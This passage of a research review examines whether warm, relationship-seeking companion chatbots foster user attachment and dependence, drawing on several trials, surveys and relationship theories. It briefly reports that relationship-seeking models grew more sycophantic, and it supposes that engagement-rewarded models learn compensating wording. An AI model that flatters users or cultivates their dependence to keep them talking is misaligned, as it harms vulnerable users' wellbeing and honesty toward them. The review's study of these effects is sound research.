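| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The chatbot's manner had its largest effect on what people felt the chatbot was, but the topic of conversation had more effect on how much they relied on it. The gap in reliance between the two kinds of topic grew over the month. However, the reliance questions covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. People who debated UK policy with it had little advice to act on, so part of the effect of topic comes from the choice of questions.

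Participants also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions. Yet they became sadder to stop talking to the chatbot, a combination Kirk and colleagues would not expect in a healthy attachment.

At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers would be shut down. For the same pay, they could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. Those who said goodbye after the month also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 compared with 35.9), so they were probably not just being polite.

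Goodbyes were most common at moderate doses but also fairly common with the coldest chatbot, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. People who had talked to the coldest version may have said goodbye to add a little warmth to a distant relationship, as Argyle and Dean would predict, or because they were curious about how it would respond. Of these people, 15.8% felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

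Relationship-seeking chatbots seem to increase people's wish for AI companionship only after repeated contact. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, but four weeks of conversations had a clear effect.

Relationship-seeking improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank. Over the month, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. On an IQ test, 0.05 standard deviations is less than one point. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly change either.

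People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than people who had talked to the model once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to a chatbot about feelings may do no direct harm but take the place of something more useful. This suggestion is tentative because it relies on comparing the two studies.

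### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking for the chatbot and wanting of it, measured by separation distress, rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal that dependency is forming.

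They summarise the effect of relationship-seeking with a figure from epidemiology, the "number needed to harm". This is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

The number was 23 for relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points (for example, roughly 25% compared with 21%). It was also 23 for emotional compared with political topics. It was 11, a difference of about 9 points, when emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with political topics with a relationship-avoiding one. This last comparison is the closest of the three to real companionship and has the strongest evidence.

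If the risk of showing the pattern were 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one, about five in six of the people who showed it with the warm chatbot would have shown it with the cold one too. Stronger cues would explain only the other one in six cases.

"Harm" is also a strong word for what Kirk and colleagues counted. They classified people by the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 40 to 41 would be in the dependency group, although the researchers also ran checks on the size of the changes. Because much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, some people may be in the group mainly because the study was ending. The figures are better read as a warning sign than as the rate at which chatbots make people dependent.

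### Memory and susceptibility

Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference. Participants easily noticed the added memory, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. But access did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, or affect participants' emotional or social health. Participants with the memory version saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points.

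One possible reason is that people can mistake a chatbot's warmth for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no access to past chats, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points more personalised. Another is that a month of ten-minute chats gives a chatbot little worth remembering. The result may not hold for someone whose companion can refer to three years of their life.

Evidence on who is most susceptible is limited. The first version of the paper reported that the chatbot had more influence on lonelier people, heavy AI users, religious people, members of racial minorities and people already enthusiastic about relationship-seeking AI. The revised discussion drops this claim, and the researchers plan to report their tests of influence, which used moral dilemmas and charity donations, in a separate paper. People who are easily persuaded to donate will not necessarily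 come to need a chatbot, so these groups should not be treated as the ones at risk of dependence.

### Does a warmer voice do the same?

Fang and colleagues ran the other large trial that varied how a chatbot communicated. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation, which made nine groups. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

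In the current version of their paper, neither the mode of conversation nor the type of topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the assigned conditions changed how people and the chatbot behaved in their conversations.

The first version, published in March 2025, reported that voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness. News stories and other papers still repeat effects from that version, but those effects should not be used as evidence about voice.

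The result that held up was that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes, so the trial doesn't show that longer use makes people more dependent.

Their reasons for talking longer could easily have affected the outcomes. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night because of the loneliness. Someone who has already become dependent will also use the chatbot more, so the dependence would be causing the longer use. There is some evidence that influence runs in both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that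 followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, which in turn seemed to make them lonelier.

The association was also weak. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that the relevant coefficients in the March version were no larger than 0.06 in either direction. Fang and colleagues have since revised that analysis, but the earlier coefficients give no reason to expect a large effect.

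### Replika against word games

In their own trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an app sold as a companion, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Of the 155 who finished, 78 were in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and support) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

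Four weeks after the trial, when participants were no longer being paid, 65 people in each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 62% of the games group had gone on playing after the trial, compared with 22% of the chatbot group who had gone on chatting. At the time of the survey, 26 people were still playing and 6 were still talking to Replika.

This is good evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot doesn't make most people dependent. It is weaker evidence about closeness cues, because a word game differs from Replika in almost every way, including that it offers a new puzzle every morning. Continued use also reflects habit. A person could play Wordle for years without feeling attached to it, while the six people who kept talking to Replika might include someone who badly needed it. If 2% of new users became dependent, a group of 78 would contain one or two of them, too few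 to show up in an average.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start were more likely to anthropomorphise Replika, or credit it with human qualities such as feelings and consciousness (a correlation of 0.40). People who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had a greater effect on their social lives (0.52). Loneliness at the start did not predict anthropomorphism.

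They combined these results in a mediation model, which estimates how much of an association passes through an intermediate step. The coefficient was 0.54 for the path from wanting company to anthropomorphism and 0.30 for the path from anthropomorphism to social impact. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29.

This pattern suggests that closeness cues could increase a chatbot's social impact by making it seem more human, but the study did not randomise how human Replika seemed. Participants rated its humanity and its impact in the same surveys, so some may have given higher answers to both. In the control group, people who anthropomorphised the word games more also reported a greater social impact from them (0.33), even though word games presumably have no human qualities. The impact people reported from Replika was also mostly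 positive, and their social health scores did not change with it.

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether the chatbot affected vulnerable people more. They used loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions to divide the chatbot group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The two subgroups did not differ significantly in the social impact they reported, but the trial could have missed a moderate difference with so few people. The researchers also did not ask participants in either subgroup whether they needed the chatbot.

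### The trials of 2026

The trials published in 2026 mostly tested whether talking to AI makes people lonelier, rather than whether stronger closeness cues make them more dependent. In France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, assigned people either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part, and that the AI group ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated their conversations as pleasant.

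In a smaller trial, Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to text a highly supportive chatbot, text another student picked at random, or write a short journal entry, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. After two weeks, the students who had texted a person were less lonely. PsyPost reports that those who had texted the chatbot were as lonely as those who had kept the journal, though their mood had improved briefly after each chat. In another smaller trial, Kirk and colleagues also found a brief improvement in mood but no lasting benefit.

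Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomised use itself, which Fang and colleagues' trial did not. They asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, by about 0.10 on a standardised scale, and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

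But 84% of these users said they used AI mostly for productivity. During the break, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. An AI assistant seems able to make people a little lonelier just by being useful, without any bond. If so, a rise in loneliness among chatbot users does not by itself show that closeness cues are the cause.

None of these three trials compared a warmer chatbot with a cooler one, and loneliness is a different outcome from dependence. The trials provide evidence about the last step of the chain, harm to the user, and suggest that some of this harm may occur without the earlier steps.

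### Why the results differ

Kirk and colleagues found that closeness cues affected attachment, while Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of voice or topic on dependence. The two results are compatible because the trials varied and measured different things.

Kirk and colleagues raised or lowered several cues together, which makes an effect easier to detect but impossible to attribute to a particular cue. A designer therefore can't use the trial to decide whether to remove the jokes, the sympathy or the invented memories. Fang and colleagues mainly varied whether people typed to ChatGPT or talked to it, and either way people could get sympathetic, attentive replies. If closeness comes mostly from wording, as the earlier research on social presence suggests, adding a voice to replies that are already warm may not increase it much.

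The outcomes measured differ just as much. Scores for emotional dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial started near the bottom of the scale, while separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial averaged in the forties out of 100. People can admit to being a bit sad when a chat ends much more easily than to needing a chatbot, so scores for separation distress have more room to change. Separation distress is also an earlier step on the way to dependence.

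A trial by Chandra and colleagues measured both attachment and dependence. As Guingrich and Graziano describe it, 89 people were encouraged to talk to a general chatbot about their feelings and relationships every day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as normal. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, as one would expect if attachment is common and only occasionally turns into dependence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a more sceptical review of 12 studies. According to the review, people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

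The effect of closeness cues may also depend on how good the chatbot is. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older social chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. Over time they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and they did not come to see it as a friend. A friendly manner evidently can't keep people interested for long when the conversation is poor.

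Participants in all of these trials also spent little time with the chatbots. Those in Guingrich and Graziano's trial who did the minimum of ten minutes a day for 21 days spent about three and a half hours with Replika. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent between 100 and 200 minutes with their chatbot. A heavy user can exceed either total in a weekend. Most participants were ordinary adults who were paid to take part, not people who had sought out a companion. The trials are therefore more informative about typical users in their first month than about the small group most likely to become dependent.

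Studies in which people only imagine using a chatbot deserve little weight here, because participants are reporting what they think would happen. In Kirk and colleagues' study, even a single real conversation did not change the wish for companionship. PsyPost describes research that used imagined scenarios, along with comments by Replika users, to study a "technology-wellbeing paradox", the idea that a chatbot can improve someone's state of mind while weakening their ties to other people. The idea is reasonable, and the French results partly fit it.

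### Does the curve confirm equilibrium theory?

In their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that appeal and attachment rose with the dose of relationship-seeking up to a moderate dose of 0.5, and were lower at the full dose of 1. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28. A moderately affectionate chatbot can therefore have the largest effect, and current models are already fairly close to that level.

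Argyle and Dean's theory seems to predict this curve, with the peak at the equilibrium level, and at least two other explanations predict it too.

Kirk and colleagues prefer an explanation based on expectations. They compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people may feel when a robot looks nearly human. On this view, users recoil when a machine shows more emotion than they expect from one, or claims experiences it cannot have had. This explanation is closer to the theories of violated expectations than to equilibrium theory, because it implies that people would accept the same warmth from a source they expected it from.

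The other possibility is that the replies were worse. Kirk and colleagues checked for this in a preliminary study of 297 people and found no significant linear trend in how coherent the replies were. That check helps, but a straight line through the five doses could be flat even if replies became slightly less coherent at both extremes. A coherent reply can also be off-putting, for example if the chatbot describes a childhood holiday. The model also became more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear, as the dose increased. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5.

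| Explanation | Why the strongest version appeals less | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium theory | It is closer than users find comfortable | Users pull back, for instance by writing less or choosing safer topics |
| Violated expectations | Users did not expect this from a machine | The drop is smaller for users who expected it, and shrinks as they get used to it |
| Awkward output | The replies are strange, false or flattering | The drop disappears when replies are equally warm but better written |

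The published results can't separate these possibilities. Compensation is a change in behaviour, so a lower likeability rating doesn't show that it happened. Someone may rate a chatbot poorly and still confide in it. Kirk and colleagues asked how comfortable people felt about disclosing personal information, but the answers don't show what people actually disclosed. The transcripts could provide a better test. If people compensated, those who had the strongest version should have written shorter or less personal messages than those who had the moderate one.

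Changes over time should help to test the second explanation, since people's expectations ought to adjust after twenty conversations. The warm versions became less engaging over the month, which could be evidence against this explanation or could reflect boredom. The statistical model also can't show whether people got used to the strongest version, because it let only the overall slope of the curve change with time, not the size of the drop at the top.

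The evidence for a curve is also weaker than the smooth line in such a graph suggests. Only one of the five doses lies beyond the peak, so the downward part depends entirely on the people who were given that dose. Each participant received only one dose, so nobody's personal limit was observed.

An average can fall even if most people have no such limit. For example, everyone might rate the moderate version 70 out of 100. If 80% of them rate the strongest version 72 and the other 20% dislike it intensely and rate it 40, the average drops to 65.6, although four in five people preferred the stronger version. If something like this happened in the trial, the people who like intense warmth most would have no limit to protect them, and they are the ones who would choose it in an app.

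The curve is therefore compatible with equilibrium theory but gives little reason to believe it over its rivals. The theory's most important claim for dependence is that each person has a level of closeness at which they start to retreat. To test that, researchers would need to expose the same people to several levels of warmth, ask them beforehand what they expect, and record both how they behave and what they say they like.

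## Do responsiveness and attachment explain dependence better than the cues?

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with a warmer chatbot were sadder when conversations ended and also felt better understood. The warmth may have made them sadder only because it made them feel understood. Or the people who became attached may have been those who needed comfort and found the chatbot always available. Each explanation draws on a theory from research on human relationships.

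### Feeling understood

The psychologists Reis and Shaver proposed in 1988 that intimacy grows through a repeated exchange. One person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first interprets the response. The first person feels closer if they conclude that the other understands, values and cares about them, a belief known as perceived responsiveness. In this account, that person's interpretation matters more than the reply itself. For example, "That sounds hard" may bring two people closer over dinner but have no effect if the listener is looking at a phone.

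In *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) tested the idea with diaries. Students filled in a form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more, rating how much each person had disclosed, how responsive the other person had been and how close they had felt. In the first study, 69 students reported on 1,494 one-to-one conversations, and in the second, 89 students reported on 3,955.

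In the second study, students felt closer in conversations where they felt understood, accepted and cared for (a correlation of 0.59). Disclosing emotions, such as a fear of never loving anyone again, also predicted closeness, but disclosing facts, such as the end of a relationship, did not.

But responsiveness explained only part of the link between disclosure and closeness. When the researchers accounted for responsiveness, the coefficient linking students' own disclosures to closeness fell from 0.31 to 0.22, or about 30%. The coefficient for the other person's disclosures fell from 0.40 to 0.32, or 20%. This second result leaves room for the cues to have their own effect, because a chatbot that talks about "itself" is using a closeness cue.

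Laurenceau and colleagues warn that feeling close to someone may make that person seem more responsive, rather than the other way around. Their second study also lost many of the 244 students who began it, because they dropped out, filled in too many forms from memory or recorded no one-to-one conversations.

### Looking for safety

John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between children and their parents. A frightened child looks for a caregiver. If the caregiver is nearby and responsive, the child calms down and goes back to playing. If not, the child calls and clings, and may eventually give up and become detached. The caregiver is a safe haven (a source of comfort) and a secure base (a source of confidence to explore). Adults rely on friends and partners in similar ways.

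*Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (Xie and Pentina, 2022) applied the theory to 14 users of Replika. Xie and Pentina recruited 12 from a Reddit forum, and the other two were apparently the researchers themselves, who had tried the app and recorded their experiences. Nine of the 14 felt some attachment, and four of these felt deeply attached or even addicted. Most had downloaded Replika because they were lonely, often during the pandemic. Some talked to it to calm down before sleep, and some thought it had made them more open with their friends.

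Cues alone don't easily explain how two of the users felt. One had spent enough time with two Replikas to reach levels 43 and 37 in the app, but felt no attachment because they were "merely programs". The other user's need for company changed more than his Replika did. He felt close to it during the pandemic, then became indifferent and rude to it once restrictions eased and he could see people again.

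Fourteen interviews are weak evidence, though, and Xie and Pentina chose attachment theory after reading them, so the same interviews can't also test it. The interviewees posted repeatedly in a Replika forum, so they were probably keener than most users. Xie and Pentina also asked how people would feel if they had to stop, rather than observing them when they did.

Even if the theory is right, attachment need not lead to dependence. A child with a reliable parent becomes more willing to explore away from that parent. By the same logic, a chatbot that worked as a secure base should make its users more confident about turning back to other people. The worrying case is a chatbot that serves only as a safe haven, which users keep returning to for comfort and little else.

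Xie and Pentina also found that many users comforted their Replika when it apologised and cheered it up when it seemed sad, although they knew it was a program. A chatbot that expresses sadness could therefore create a bond by making users feel needed, even if it is poor at comforting them.

### A plain chatbot and a gushing one

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dog died on Tuesday and that she filled his bowl this morning out of habit. A gushing but inattentive chatbot might answer, "Oh no, sweetheart! I'm always here for you. Any fun plans tonight?" A plain but attentive one might answer, "You must have done that every morning for years. Was today the first time since Tuesday?"

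She should feel closer to the first chatbot if closeness cues create the bond, and to the second if responsiveness does. Attachment theory predicts that she will return to whichever one calms her down, provided it is available the next time she is upset.

| Situation | Cues | Responsiveness | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of small talk with a warm chatbot | The bond grows | It grows little, because the user reveals little | It grows little unless the user needs comfort |
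| The user's troubles end | The bond continues | It continues if the user still confides | It weakens |
| The chatbot is often unavailable in a crisis | Little change if its manner stays warm | The user feels less cared for | The user seeks it more urgently, then may detach |

These predictions are simplified, and the accounts overlap. Warm wording can make people feel valued and cared for even when the reply ignores what they wrote. Only feeling understood seems to require a reply that fits what they wrote, and even that may be easy to fake. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warmer chatbots more understanding but no more helpful.

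### Experiments on warm and factual chatbots

The most direct test of the responsiveness account with chatbots is in *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026). In its first experiment, 163 people chatted freely with a warm, empathetic "relational" chatbot, a factual one or one with default settings. People felt closest to the relational chatbot. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the conversations lasted eight minutes and that the default version performed much like the factual one.

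The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the depth of the conversation. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, a set of questions designed to make strangers feel close. Style again had a clear effect on closeness. Depth affected closeness only indirectly. People who were asked deeper questions disclosed more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

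This is the sequence that Reis and Shaver described. However, Telari and colleagues randomised only the style and the questions, and they measured disclosure and responsiveness. Someone who liked the chatbot for another reason could therefore have confided in it more and also rated it as more responsive. The relational style also combined warmth with empathy, so we can't tell from the experiments how people would respond to the plain, attentive chatbot in the example. A single conversation is also too short to make anyone dependent.

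If people respond to what a reply means to them, it should matter who they think wrote it. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that people felt closer to an AI than to a human after emotional conversations, but only when they thought the AI was human. According to Tech Edition's *Study finds emotional bonds with AI can rival human conversation*, 492 people had these 15-minute text conversations. The cue account doesn't easily explain this result, because labelling the AI as human doesn't change its wording. Reis and Shaver's account could explain it, because a sympathetic reply is less convincing as a sign of care if you doubt that its author can care.

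Other evidence conflicts with this. In Folk, Yu and Dunn's *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. Their feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human. Perhaps whether the partner is human matters less to people when they share good news than when they share something painful.

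Responsiveness therefore has good support as an explanation of closeness, at least within one conversation. It explains dependence less well. Over the month that Kirk and colleagues studied, people's ratings of feeling understood fell by about 1.7 points a week, while their sadness about stopping grew. If feeling understood were the main source of attachment, the two should have risen together.

### Posts and interviews from companion users

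Studies of long-term users can provide evidence that short experiments can't, but these users chose to use a companion. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared what 1,984 Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The researchers matched these users with 5,849 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, 5,657 users of voice assistants and 6,770 people who had not posted about AI assistants. They matched on how much people posted, the words they used and signs of poor mental health.

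Software trained to recognise lonely or suicidal language then classified the posts. Replika use increased lonely language by an estimated 63% to 106% and suicidal language by an estimated 28% to 52%, depending on the comparison group. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first causal, long-term examinations of AI companions, but also reports the researchers' caution that the study does not settle whether these companions help or harm.

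"Causal" is too strong. Matching and before-and-after comparisons can remove stable differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to be lonely, but not the effects of an event that happens just as a person takes up Replika. Many of the people Yuan and colleagues interviewed had turned to a companion after a bereavement or a breakup, either of which would also make someone's posts sadder.

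The figures have two further problems. Lonely language hardly changed among the Replika users (an average change of 0.03), while it fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47), so most of the difference seems to come from other people's posts becoming less lonely. The researchers also dated the start of use from a person's first post in a Replika forum, and apparently kept later posts from those forums in the analysis. If so, only the second year could include posts from forums where people discuss loneliness and their companions.

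The 18 interviews can't show how common any experience is, but they help to compare the explanations. One woman complained that her companion did not understand her "fully like a real person would have". Yet she said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. When she tried to put human contact first, she ended up in bed, chatting with Replika. She still depended on it although she didn't feel fully understood, which fits an explanation based on comfort and availability better than one based on feeling understood. Another participant used a chatbot as one might use a secure base, to rehearse a conversation with a friend.

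In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the roles people give their companion chatbots. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions and sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, coach and philosopher. They then inferred signs of behavioural addiction from the text. Of the posts about chatbots as romantic partners, 38% described using the chatbot to manage moods and 15% described strong attachment. Disruption to daily life and relationships was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

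If affectionate wording were the main cause of harm, we would expect romantic companions to do the most damage. But people may turn to a coach because their work or relationships are already in trouble, and the percentages describe what people chose to post, not how many users had a problem. For the largest community, Character.AI's, the researchers kept only posts with many upvotes, which may favour dramatic stories. Their "attachment" category also covers escalating use, so it can't be compared directly with separation distress.

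### Loneliness as cause, consequence and confounder

Experiments show that companions relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness before and after a single session and, in a separate study with a control group, over seven days. Julian De Freitas and colleagues conclude, as quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that companions reduce momentary loneliness "at least at the time scales of a day and a week". The usual explanation, according to the research review in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), is that users feel heard.

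This relief is compatible with the month-long trials that found no lasting benefit, or even more loneliness. Suppose a man's loneliness is 6 out of 10 every evening, falls to 4 while he talks to a companion chatbot and is back at 6 the next day. After a month he has had thirty better evenings but is as lonely as before. Those evenings may be well worth having for someone who is housebound. They also give the man a reason to come back every night, so relief could lead to dependence even if the chatbot doesn't make him lonelier.

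Loneliness can lead people to use companion chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano note that people who seek them out often give loneliness as a reason. Loneliness may also change how people see the chatbot. Fabes and colleagues cite a study in which lonelier people credited chatbots with more human qualities, trusted them more and felt more emotionally connected to them. In their own trial, Guingrich and Graziano found no link between loneliness and crediting the chatbot with human qualities, perhaps because they assigned people to use Replika instead of studying people who had chosen it.

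The evidence that companions cause isolation over longer periods is weaker. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use later, which was associated with less time with other people and, through that, with lower well-being. These indirect effects were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, and heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end.

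The researchers measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so the results would look the same whether someone had lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI or had neglected friends for it.

The survey also gives little support to the idea that confiding in a chatbot leads people to use it more. People who disclosed more at the start did not use it more intensively a year later (a coefficient of −0.03), nor were they more likely to still be using it. Heavy use at the start predicted more disclosure later (0.28). The survey did not measure how responsive the chatbot seemed, so it only partly tests Reis and Shaver's account.

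Finally, loneliness can lead people both to choose a warm companion and to become dependent on it, as in the earlier example of an app with two personas. Surveys and Reddit posts can't rule out this confounder.

### What the cues add

Random assignment in Kirk and colleagues' trial made loneliness and other traits similar, on average, between people given warm chatbots and people given cold ones. Sessions were also short for everyone, so differences in time spent were small. Relationship-seeking chatbots still raised separation distress, so the cues increase attachment in a way that neither user traits nor time spent can explain.

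The cues may still contribute to dependence by making the chatbot seem responsive. If warmth makes users feel understood, and feeling understood makes them attached, then responsiveness is a step between the cue and the bond, not an alternative explanation. A study that compared only users who feel equally understood would remove this effect, so warmth would look irrelevant even though it was a cause.

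Time spent with a chatbot is harder to judge because it can be both a cause and a result of attachment. *Friend, mentor, lover* (Xie, Pentina and Hancock, 2023) found that attachment strengthened the link between engaging with a chatbot and developing a relationship with it. An hour a day may therefore be a stronger sign of a developing relationship in a more attached user.

On present evidence, responsiveness explains feelings of closeness to a chatbot better than the cues do, though warm wording is partly what makes a chatbot seem responsive. Attachment theory is the most plausible explanation of who becomes dependent and when, because it includes the user's distress and the chatbot's constant availability, but it is the least tested of the three.

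### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could randomly assign people to use one of four chatbots for three months, each with warm or plain wording and either attentive or inattentive to what the user writes. Independent judges would read samples of the conversations to check that the warm versions were not also more attentive. During a planned break of several days, participants would report how much they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. The simplest forms of two accounts predict the following results, shown as invented scores out of 100.

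| Chatbot | Distress if only cues matter | Distress if only responsiveness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and attentive | 40 | 40 |
| Warm but inattentive | 40 | 30 |
| Plain but attentive | 30 | 40 |
| Plain and inattentive | 30 | 30 |

If warmth works by making people feel understood, users should rate the warm but inattentive chatbot high on perceived responsiveness too, at least until they notice that it isn't following what they say.

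To test attachment theory, the researchers would also ask participants to keep a short daily record of bad events. The theory predicts that distress during the break will be greatest among people who had a hard month and found comfort in the chatbot, whichever version they used. The researchers could make the chatbot unavailable on randomly chosen evenings to see whether people sought it more urgently. They could also limit half of each group to 15 minutes a day and let the rest talk for as long as they liked, to test whether extra time adds to dependence.

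Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of people with plain chatbots and 8% of those with warm ones became dependent, researchers would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total, about 2,100, is slightly more than in Kirk and colleagues' main trial. Finding out whether warmth matters more for lonely people would take many more participants.

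The inattentive versions also raise an ethical problem, since some participants would confide in a chatbot designed to miss what they mean. Researchers could exclude anyone in serious distress, but according to attachment theory, those people would form the strongest bonds.

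## Which changes to a chatbot's behaviour do the theories support?

Nobody has run that trial yet, but companies have to decide now how their chatbots behave. They could make the chatbots less warm or more reserved, remove a voice or an avatar, stop them from pressing users to stay, or limit what they remember. The theories of closeness give stronger support for some of these changes, and the experiments for others.

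### Capping warmth

Limiting a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour to reduce attachment could make users more attached if the company removes only the most extreme behaviour, because attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial peaked at a dose of 0.5.

Suppose separation distress averages 42 out of 100 at a dose of 0, 45 at 0.3, 47 at 0.5 and 43 at 1. These scores are invented, but they follow the shape of the curve. An app has 1,000 users, and the company is considering three caps.

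| Dose | Average distress | Users with no cap | Cap at 0.5 | Cap at 0.3 | Cap at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Average for all users | | 45.0 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 |

The cap at 0.5 makes things worse, the cap at 0.3 changes nothing on average, and only the cap at 0 helps. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical 2025 model was already near 0.3, so a rule that kept every chatbot at that level would achieve almost nothing in this example.

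The example assumes that doses were assigned at random, as in the trial. In a real app, the 300 users with the warmest version may have chosen it because they love it. If their distress is 60 at a dose of 1 and would be 55 at 0.5, capping the dose at 0.5 would lower the overall average from 50.1 to 48.6. A company would have to measure attachment among its own users to know which case applied.

Users enjoy a less warm chatbot somewhat less, but the difference is smaller than their first impressions suggest, because much of the appeal of the warm versions wore off during the trial. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth appeals most. Companies that do this will overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run.

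Less warmth may also give people a clearer idea of what they are talking to. After a month, people who used relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI 11 points higher on a 100-point scale for how conscious it seems, and 5 points higher for whether it really is conscious.

Argyle and Dean's theory is little help in choosing a cap on warmth. It implies that people will withdraw from excessive warmth on their own, so the most extreme warmth is the least urgent to reduce. The trial supports a large reduction better than a small one, but it shows a drop in attachment, and its evidence on dependence is much weaker. The cap would also have to be built into the model, because users can override instructions given to it.

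### Taking away the voice or the face

Argyle and Dean's idea of compensation gives a reason to doubt that removing one channel will do much to reduce closeness. A user who can no longer hear a companion's voice may make up for it by writing more personal messages. The chatbot has no comfortable level of closeness to restore, but training could lead it to compensate too. If a company rewards its model for keeping people talking, the model will tend to learn wording that makes up for the missing voice.

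A chatbot can even convey physical gestures in text, and removing its avatar would not stop this. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. One man's companion described its own gestures in writing, including a proud smile and "a long, warm hug".

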